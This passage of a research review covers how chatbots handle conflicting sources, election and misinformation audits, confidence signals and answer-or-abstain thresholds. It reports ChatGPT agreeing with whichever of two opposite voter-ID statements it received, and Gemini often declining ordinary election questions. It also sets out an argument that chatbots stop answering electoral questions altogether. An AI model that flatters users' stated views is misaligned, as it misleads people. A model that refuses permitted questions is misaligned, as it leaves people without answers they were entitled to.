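Contested questions were by far the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, gave a suitable answer to 36% of them, compared with 74–83% for the other types. When it failed, it gave only one side or heavily favoured one. On questions with a settled answer, its typical fault was expressing unwarranted doubt. Telling a model to be more cautious or more direct would therefore fix one of these problems and worsen the other.

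Making models name the type of conflict before answering raised the share of suitable answers by 9 percentage points on average. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, nearly all of the gain came from contested questions, where the share doubled to 73%. Answers to questions without a conflict got slightly worse. When the researchers supplied the correct type, the average gain was 24 points, so the models could often write a suitable answer once the type was identified.

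### Cheaper classifiers

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheaper "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text, could name the type of conflict. On 406 of the CONFLICTS questions, the 11 decision models were right 50–67% of the time, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70% for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

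The decision models cost at most $0.41 per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For eight of them, sending Gemini the quarter of questions the model was least certain about gave results statistically indistinguishable from using Gemini for every question, at 25–37% of the cost.

Removing the publication dates from the pages made no measurable difference. Khatri and colleagues suggest that the models recognise outdated pages by their content, including phrases such as "former" and "as of". If so, the models are likely to mistake an old page for a current one if it states its facts in the present tense.

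To test whether models could detect false pages, the researchers took 96 questions on which the pages agreed and rewrote one page for each question to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets of pages as misinformation, along with 3% of the unaltered ones. The decision models detected between 7% and 67% of the altered sets, and those that detected the most also raised the most false alarms.

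It is less clear that naming the type improves the final answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the answers, giving the writer a predicted type raised the share of suitable answers from 88% to 92%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the judge, predicted types brought no gain, though correct types still did. In the original study, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same instructions had scored 66% without a type, compared with 88% here. Judges evidently differ in strictness by far more than the gain from predicted types.

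### Scoring an answer against every page

Most automatic checks of factual accuracy accept a claim if any page supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead compare each claim with every page separately. A language model splits the answer into single claims, then labels each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores follow:

Count = claims that some pages support and others contradict ÷ all claims

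Ratio = the average, over all claims, of contradicting pages ÷ (supporting + contradicting pages)

If seven pages support a claim and three contradict it, the ratio is 0.3, the share of pages that contradict it. A lower ratio is better, because a page counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim. For example, "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with pages that list medical exceptions. Those pages and the ones that recommend vaccination both support "Most people should get vaccinated, but some with severe allergies should not."

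Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports on 100 contested topics, using pages that disagreed. For between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports, some pages supported the claim and others contradicted it. Asking the models to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this share by only 1–2 percentage points. More detailed rules worked no better, and raised the share for Qwen3-32B to 56%.

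The researchers suggest that the detailed rules scored poorly because a sentence such as "A reports X, while B reports Y" may be split into two claims, each of which some pages contradict. If so, the score penalises an answer for attributing each view to its source, which is a good way to describe a disagreement.

### Popular myths

Most rules for spotting risky questions fail on popular myths. A popular myth appears in many documents and never changes, so a system that looked up only rare or changeable facts would answer from memory. The more often the myth appears in the training text, the more likely the model is to repeat it. Asking the question several times may not reveal the error either, because a model that has learned a myth can give the same wrong answer every time.

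Search helps only if the model relies on the right pages. Wan, Wallace and Klein found in 2024 that a page's relevance to the question strongly affected how persuasive it was to a model. The models of the time largely ignored things that people look for, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. A page that repeats a myth in the words of the question could therefore persuade a model more than a careful page that uses different words.

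Liu and colleagues tested whether pointing out disagreement to a model improves its accuracy. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Four models read ten search results for each question, chose between two options, and got 81–85% right. The researchers then checked each answer for conflicting pages, told the model about any they found, and asked again. Accuracy rose to 83–89%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained the most. Among its answers with conflicting pages, it corrected 37 of the 50 wrong ones and changed 5 of the 171 right ones to wrong ones.

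One of the spoiled answers in the tests across the four models was to the question of whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After it was informed that the pages disagreed, it changed its answer to say that chewing gum was illegal too, citing several "authoritative" documents.

Disagreement among pages gave the models a reason to look again, but they still had to decide which pages to trust. Counting pages isn't enough, since many can repeat the same mistake, and if they all do, there is no disagreement to detect. For a question of law, the text of the law should outweigh any number of pages that misdescribe it. ConflictScore treats all pages alike. When Liu and colleagues had one model rate the pages' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

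### Elections and geopolitics

The largest audits of AI answers about politics suggest that errors come mainly from causes other than disagreement among sources, although politics is where people might most expect disagreement to cause them. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on American elections in June 2026, using 20 questions about each of ten states in English and Spanish, with web search on. Fifteen were ordinary voters' questions about topics such as registration and postal voting. The other five were leading questions built on false or misleading claims, for example about voting machines or votes by noncitizens.

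71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% left out something important, 6% were outdated and 6% were wrong in other ways. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models got 61–66%. Across all six models, the accurate and complete share fell to 55% in Spanish, mostly because answers left out more.

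Many of the worst errors followed changes in state law. In 2024 Minnesota began letting any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but models often answered that the witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. In Arizona, voters whose signature doesn't match have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the mismatch. Every model except Gemini gave the older deadline of five business days. Nobody disputes the new deadline, but De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information on it was hard to find, which would make it both a changed fact and a rare one.

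Models did much better on the leading questions, refuting 91% of the false or misleading claims in English and affirming 1%, or 4 answers out of 300. They did best on specific allegations about past elections, which journalists had already checked. They were vaguer about general worries such as "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's completed ballots. In North Carolina, only Grok refuted a claim about it.

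The researchers chose states with recent legal changes and past controversies, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. They asked each question once, and reached five of the six models through developer channels rather than the consumer apps. A language model graded the answers to leading questions, and analysts checked 5% of them. ChatGPT may have improved since, because OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now uses voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with election officials.

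Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit from May 2026, reports a 90% chance that a chatbot's answer about the midterm elections has a material flaw. The company put 3,136 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. AI judges, which agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, graded the answers for accuracy, neutrality and choice of sources.

An answer counted as flawed if it failed any one of these tests. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore failed only for their political lean or sources, and the judges noticed no factual error in them.

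The factual errors that Forum AI describes mostly concern recent, obscure details. Gemini said that some health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65–67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Claude credited Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier, with remarks that the broadcaster NPR had attributed to Adelita Grijalva. Forum AI picked these few examples, so they don't show how common each cause of error is. Across all subjects, 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, against 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. ChatGPT's 9% is only approximate, because it is smaller than the 14% of cases in which judges and experts disagreed.

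Disagreement matters more for neutrality, and almost a quarter of all answers failed the neutrality test. Forum AI gave each chatbot two opposite statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever statement it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without taking a side. An accuracy score could not measure this difference, because there is no right answer for a grader to look up.

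On foreign policy, 35% of answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet, such as China's Global Times. In a dispute between governments, such an outlet can show what its government claims, but it isn't an independent source on who is right. Forum AI counts any such citation as a flaw, even if the answer is accurate.

### False claims in the news

Chatbots do much worse on claims that have only just begun to spread than on the old election claims. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026).

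The two audits are not directly comparable. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a caveat. It tests ten claims with three styles of prompt, so a single answer changes a chatbot's score by more than 3 percentage points. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it now offers its own chatbot, which it promotes as more trustworthy than the leading ones.

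Still, unlike with old claims, the first pages about a new claim may all come from the people spreading it. In a round of tests in 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated an invented story about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The Decoder traces the story to the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites set up to feed disinformation to AI systems. Credible sources didn't disagree about the story, but few of them were likely to have written about it, so accurate accounts were rarer than false ones.

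Full Fact's test of chatbots on claims it was about to debunk fits this explanation. Most of the 39 major errors it recorded concerned pictures and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all called the picture real, then corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, so some errors may have occurred only because a chatbot couldn't examine the picture. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

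In a separate daily test, the charity Full Fact asked chatbots about longer-running subjects, including voter ID and asylum support. It found that no chatbot repeated the central falsehood on any of the more sensitive questions.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a direct test of whether missing evidence causes models' errors. Researchers gave models summaries of articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best set-up scored 0.90 out of 1 at judging claims, up from 0.27 without the summaries. But the summaries may state PolitiFact's verdict outright, so the test shows that models can use a reliable verdict but doesn't show that they could reach one from raw evidence.

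### Abstaining or describing the disagreement

Some researchers think chatbots should not answer questions on certain subjects. After studying the 2024 European Parliament elections, Democracy Reporting International recommended that chatbots stop trying to answer electoral questions and refer users to official sources, according to its *Inconsistent and Unreliable*. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that Google's Gemini often declined such questions before that year's British election, while ChatGPT-4o usually answered and was right 78% of the time. A wrong answer about voting can make someone lose their vote, and an official website usually has the right answer. Declining to answer also prevents a chatbot from pushing users towards one side of a political argument.

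Cattan and colleagues favour describing the disagreement. With a refusal, the user doesn't learn who disagrees or why, and has to sort through the same search results alone. Declining to discuss a debunked claim may also mislead users into thinking the matter is still open, and NewsGuard records such replies as failures to refute the claim.

These two positions are partly about different questions. Most questions about how to vote have one uncontested answer, which depends on the place and the date, and the argument for abstaining on them is that an AI's answer may be outdated or incomplete. That argument doesn't apply to whether voter ID laws are a good idea, a question with no answer on any official website.

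A system that abstained whenever pages differ would also skip many questions it could answer. In CONFLICTS, it would skip 297 of the 458 questions, although only 115 of those are contested. The other 182 have good answers that combine the pages, use the newest or ignore a false one. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which search returned contradictory evidence for 25% of open-domain questions, even though the questions were unambiguous.

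A system that describes a disagreement must decide which sources are credible enough to include. It can err by presenting a debunked claim as one side of a debate or by leaving out a view that serious researchers hold. Models also tend to favour one side when they try to summarise several, as their low scores on contested questions in CONFLICTS show.

When a question really is contested, it is usually better for a system to describe the disagreement, because it can then give the user the evidence without choosing a side. If a user asks about fasting with diabetes, for example, the system can report that a few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs, that other sources advise people with diabetes not to fast, and that the user should ask a doctor before trying it. But the system has to notice the disagreement first, and it may not if its search returns only one side's pages.

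## Signals of confidence and the errors they miss

To notice that an answer may be wrong, a system needs a confidence signal, a number that tracks how likely the answer is to be right. The main kinds are based on the probability of the answer's tokens, the agreement between repeated answers, the model's stated confidence, or its internal state. Most of them detect uncertainty, so they work best when a model is guessing. They can miss errors when a model has learned an outdated fact or a popular myth, because it may repeat the error without showing uncertainty.

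### Calibration and ranking

A signal is calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. It ranks well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A signal can have either property without the other, as the table shows for two invented signals applied to the same ten answers.

| Signal | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
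|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 98% | 0.29 | 1 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

Expected calibration error = the sum, over all groups, of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

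With signal B, all ten answers fall into the top group. Their average confidence is 98.7%, but only 70% are right, so the error is 0.287.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Signal B orders all 21 correctly, while signal A ties on every pair. If B had placed one wrong answer above four of the right ones, it would have ordered 17 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.81.

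Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Anyone with a set of graded answers could relabel B's 99% as 100% and its 98% as 0%. Relabelling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same value. Research on detecting errors therefore mostly reports AUROC, which measures ranking. But AUROC depends on which errors a test includes, so a signal can score 0.9 on one set of errors and 0.5 on another.

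### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities, which some companies do not release |
| Agreement between repeated answers | About ten more answers, plus comparing them | Text only |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens | Text only |
| Probe | Almost none, once researchers have trained it on graded answers | Internal states, which only open models and a model's own developer can provide |

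As a model writes an answer, the software can record the probability of each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. For three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50%, the product is 36%. Long answers have low products even when each token has a high probability, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 71% here.

Training that turns a base model into an assistant makes these probabilities less trustworthy. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five open base models with their assistant versions on questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The expected calibration error was roughly four times as high or more in the assistant versions. The paper's tables give different values for some of the same models, but the error rises in all of them.

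Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so that each looks uncertain even though all three give the same answer.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoid this problem by measuring how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The system asks the same question ten times, letting the software pick tokens partly at random. A second language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If *p* is the share of answers in a group,

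Semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

with the sum taken over all groups. It is 0 when all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.3 when all ten differ. The table uses invented answers.

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy by wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra" (5), "It's Canberra" (3), "The capital is Canberra" (2) | 1.03 | 0 |
| Year a small-town bridge opened | "1911" (4), "1908" (3), "1913" (2), "1902" (1) | 1.28 | 1.28 |

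For the bridge, the sum is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 1.28. Grouping the answers by meaning shows that the model is uncertain only about the bridge, whereas the two questions look about equally uncertain when judged by wording alone.

This version counts answers. Another version weights them by their token probabilities, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well, so the method also works for chatbots that don't provide those probabilities.

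Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. It best detects errors that change from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 answered in one attempt that it shapes the cell's internal skeleton, in another that it regulates the shuffling of genes, and in a third that it controls the production of fats. Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the system put them in different groups and raised a false alarm.

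Semantic entropy doesn't always beat signals that take less computation. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. On its scale, 0 means a method is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it always discards the wrong answers first. On questions with a single right answer, semantic entropy scored 0.59, the probability of the answer's tokens 0.58 and stated confidence 0.61, so sampling repeatedly gained almost nothing. But *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), which tested the model that Apple runs on its devices, found that agreement among five answers beat the best single-answer signal by 0.19 AUROC on TriviaQA. A developer would have to test whether the extra answers are worth the computation for a particular model.

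Two methods reduce the computation required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that matches the usual performance with 41% fewer samples on average. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state without resampling, but it is less accurate than methods that use ten times as much computation.

### Stated confidence

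A system can also ask the model how confident it is. The model generates its reply as text, like any other answer, so the confidence it states may not match its token probabilities or how often it would repeat its answer. Apple's model gave an average confidence of about 99%, so its stated confidence could barely help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10. Models of all sizes were overconfident. They also gave six other ratings, such as how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. Replacing confidence with each model's best rating raised AUROC by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on task difficulty and whether the models were open.

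Some of that gain comes from picking the best of several ratings after seeing the results. The gain may also be smaller for factual questions, because effort was the best predictor on tasks that needed reasoning, but ability and confidence were better predictors on tasks that mainly required recall.

A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the signal, so it needs access to token probabilities. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70.

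### Probes

For each token, every layer of a model computes an internal state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the internal state at one layer and one token, and label each of the model's answers right or wrong. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the saved numbers. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of those numbers.

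In the semantic entropy study, a probe of this kind had an average AUROC of only 0.69, and it did worse on question sets other than the one it was trained on. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.86–0.96 with newer models. But those figures cover only errors that vary between attempts, because the study separately tested errors that a model repeats every time.

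*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which a probe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, using only the model's internal state right after it reads the question. A system could use such a probe to decide to search before it writes anything.

### How a model comes to answer or decline

Some researchers study which parts of a model cause it to answer. Earlier work identified internal circuits that respond to whether a model recognises the subject of a question, and found that false answers can result when these circuits misfire. Even when these circuits work, a model may recognise the subject, such as Dickens, without knowing the answer, such as which ship he took to America.

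Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the scores a model gives to all possible tokens just before it writes the first one. They took the highest score among tokens that don't begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score among tokens that do, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

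In tests of ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained considerable information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find which components produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a dial that could turn its output up or down. They tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to open all the dials in one run and to close them all in another. The components whose dials resisted the pressure form the circuit, typically about 5% of the model's components. Those that promote answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention mostly act later, often too weakly to reverse a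 lean towards answering that has already built up.

Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that used the whole circuit's activity improved both kinds of decision. It was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, 12 points more than the models' own margin, and wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. Semantic entropy was little better than guessing on this task, with an average AUROC of 0.53.

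The study tested only questions that a model cannot answer from the information it has. It therefore doesn't show that the circuit could stop a model from giving wrong answers to answerable questions, such as one asking for a former prime minister's name.

### Rare facts

Agreement between repeated answers is most useful for rare facts. If a model never learned when a bridge opened, it usually won't give any one year a high probability, so its answers tend to differ.

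However, *The Alignment Paradox* found that finished models also make confident errors about rare facts. Errors made with at least 95% confidence were many times more common than in the base models, but still affected less than a tenth of all questions. On PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. When the researchers resampled answers from two of the models with a typical amount of randomness, about 70% of the confident errors appeared again.

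*The Alignment Paradox* also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in finished ones. That drop is probably not general, since Farquhar and colleagues got 0.79 with models that had also been through this kind of training. The paper's resampling concentrated on confident errors, which are the hardest for semantic entropy to detect.

### Facts that changed after the cutoff

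If a model has learned only the old version of a fact, it may give that version every time. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues tested whether confidence signals can identify such facts in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). They wrote 3,511 dated questions about 1,342 Wikidata facts on heads of government, coaches, chairs of organisations, and owners. One question was who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Llama 2, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf, but the governor was Josh Shapiro.

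The researchers counted a fact as changed if a different person or organisation held the role in April 2026 than at the model's cutoff. They then measured how well each signal separated changed facts from unchanged ones. Token probabilities, semantic entropy, and probes for correctness or uncertainty had average AUROCs of 0.49–0.56, close to guessing. A probe trained to recognise changed facts reached 0.80–0.93, depending on the model.

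Elbadry and colleagues tested the probe on facts absent from its training data so that it could not succeed by memorising them. They also used only questions about years after the model's cutoff. When they included earlier years, the AUROC rose to 0.94–0.98, because a late year in the question is a clue that the fact has changed.

The comparison favours the dedicated probe because it was the only linear probe trained on examples of changed facts. The test also measures how well a signal detects changed facts rather than wrong answers, so a signal would lose points for correctly flagging the models' many wrong answers about unchanged facts.

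A simulation closer to practical use ranked the answers by each signal and replaced the top fifth with correct answers from the database. The table shows how many of the outdated facts were in that fifth.

| How the system chose which answers to check | Outdated facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for right and wrong answers | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
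| How often the fact changed before the cutoff | 49% |
| Probe for changed facts | 63% |

Checking answers with high token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, found more than twice as many outdated facts as random checks. Entropy therefore tends to be somewhat higher when an answer is outdated. Among answers about changed facts that named someone who had left before the cutoff, 31% had lower entropy than the median right answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if entropy carried no information. But checking the fifth of answers with the highest entropy still missed more than half of the outdated facts.

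A rule that ignores the model did slightly better than entropy. It estimates the chance of a change from how often the role changed hands before the cutoff and how much time has passed since. A football coach would therefore score higher than someone who has owned a company for decades. Unlike the probe, the rule doesn't need the model's internal states, but it does need a record of past changes, so it cannot rank the 8% of questions about facts with no earlier change.

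A model's internal state contains some sign of events after its training ended. The state could reflect how often a role changes hands, but that is not the whole explanation. On the questions that the history rule could rank, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the rule. On facts with no earlier change, the probe still reached 0.78.

Elbadry and colleagues also gave pairs of models the same questions about changes that happened between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score at least 97.5% of the time. This suggests that the probes detect something specific to each model, but each model had its own probe, so differences between the probes could explain some of the result. The study does not establish what in training produces the signal.

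The probe is weaker for facts that are also rare. The researchers counted how often each fact's office-holders appeared near a date or a word such as "former" in a large open collection of web text, which they used as a stand-in for the models' training data. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest.

The probe would also miss many outdated answers because it is designed to treat facts that changed before the cutoff as unchanged. It would not flag answers like the old provinces in the Vietnamese study. Such answers were common in Elbadry and colleagues' data. Across the six models, about 1,900 answers named a former office-holder even though the office had not changed hands since the cutoff, compared with 850 outdated answers about facts that changed after it.

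The six models in the main experiment are small and old, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. It is unknown whether larger, newer models contain the same signal, and for closed models, only the developers could check.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan and colleagues measured how well signals detect consistent errors, whatever their cause. They asked four open models questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and sampled 15 more answers to each question. They called an error consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models and question sets.

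| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe that also uses a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on consistent errors partly because the researchers selected those errors for perfect agreement. Some right answers vary, so semantic entropy can rate them as less reliable than the consistent errors, which is why some of its scores are under 0.5. The declines for the other signals are more informative because the selection didn't use those signals directly.

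Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, checking whether answers agree will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

Confidence signals miss errors in newer models too. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 456 multiple-choice questions that depended on a definition the model had not been given. Disagreement across ten samples, the entropy of its choices and its stated confidence each predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The model often chose the same wrong option each time, so asking it again did little to reveal the error.

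Popular myths are especially hard to detect by asking again. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but most of both varied very little. Probes of internal states reached 0.77–0.92 on the same set, so those states contained information that the repeated answers did not. But a probe needs labelled examples, and it may work less well on new myths than on those it was trained on. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on one question set and tested on the other had AUROCs of only 0.69–0.79 for consistent errors.

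A second model can help detect errors because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first one's answer and trained a probe on the second model's internal state as well. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses disagreement between models as a separate signal. Among the answers a model gave consistently, other models disagreed more with the wrong ones.

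This approach probably works less well for myths and outdated facts. Models trained on much the same web text can learn the same myth, and models with similar cutoffs can all miss the same change. A second model with a later cutoff would be a better check on recent changes, but it would usually be better to ask that model instead.

### Contested questions and conflicting documents

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it is hard to apply to contested questions. The closest evidence comes from *Why Don't You Know?*, which tested signals on 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had more than one. The third left out so much context that the model needed to ask what the user meant.

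All 16 methods did worse when several answers were right. On the scale from 0 to 1, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and the score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. A model that names the Royalists in one attempt and the Parliamentarians in the next looks uncertain, although both answers are right. On the underspecified questions, the signals showed too little uncertainty, so a system that relied on them would often answer when it should have asked for clarification.

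A system that measures confidence by whether a model's repeated answers agree could misread a contested question. The model may take different sides in different attempts, which looks the same as guessing, or take the same side every time, which makes the answer look settled. Either way, the system can't tell that credible sources disagree without checking them.

In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the narrower conflict between what a model has learned and a text it retrieves. Their system, SABER, has the model answer several times from memory and several times from the text, writing out its reasoning each time. The model then reviews each piece of reasoning while SABER records the model's internal state. Two small classifiers use these records, along with the model's state after it has read only the question, to estimate the chance that each answer is right. SABER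 gives the answer with the higher estimate, or can abstain if both are low.

To train and test the classifiers, Zhu and colleagues ran four open models on about 69,000 pairs of questions and texts and recorded whether the answers from memory and from the text were right. On ConflictBank, one of the five sources of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B got 69% right with ordinary retrieval and 80% with SABER. SABER gave the right answer 88% of the time when only the answer from memory was right, compared with 2% for ordinary retrieval, and 97% of the time when only the answer from the text was right.

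The gain was uneven. On Natural Questions, SABER scored 52%, while a method that retrains the model itself scored 61%. SABER also takes a lot of computation, since it needs several rounds of reasoning for both memory and the text. The four models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Judging the two answers separately has an advantage over choosing a source, because both can be wrong. If a user asks about a tax rate that has changed twice, the model may recall the first rate and retrieve a page with the second, both outdated. But SABER learns to judge memory from examples of right and wrong answers, as did the probe that found only 29% of outdated facts in Elbadry and colleagues' simulation. SABER may therefore classify the first rate as correct, particularly if the model gives it in every attempt.

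## Choosing which questions to answer

A confidence signal is useful only if the system has a rule for acting on it, usually a threshold. The system answers when its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstains, searches or passes the question to a person. This is called selective prediction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes it as two separate functions, one that chooses the answer and one that decides whether to give it. A developer can therefore make a system more cautious by raising the threshold, without retraining the model.

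### Risk–coverage curves

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, but it usually also raises selective risk. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. The table shows some points on the curve for ten hypothetical answers, with confidence from 99% down to 45%. The fifth, eighth and tenth most confident answers are wrong.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
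|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 71% | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 45% | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

If the signal ranked the answers perfectly, the three wrong ones would come last, and the system could answer 70% of the questions without an error. If the signal carried no information, the risk would be about 30% at any coverage. The curve depends only on the order of the answers, so improving the signal's calibration without changing that order doesn't change the curve.

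Researchers summarise a curve by the area under it, or by the largest coverage that keeps the risk within a target. With a target of 15%, this system can answer 70% of the questions. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the risk. Raising it from 80% to 90% removes two right answers and no wrong ones, so the risk rises from 14% to 20%.

### How the penalty for errors sets the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is more than zero only if

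*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. The net score on AA-Omniscience has a penalty of one point, so to score well, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of half a point, it should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds one in three.

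Kalai and colleagues want tests to state their penalties, and they set those penalties by using the rule in reverse. For a confidence target *t*, the penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above the target. Their preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3, which is the value *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.

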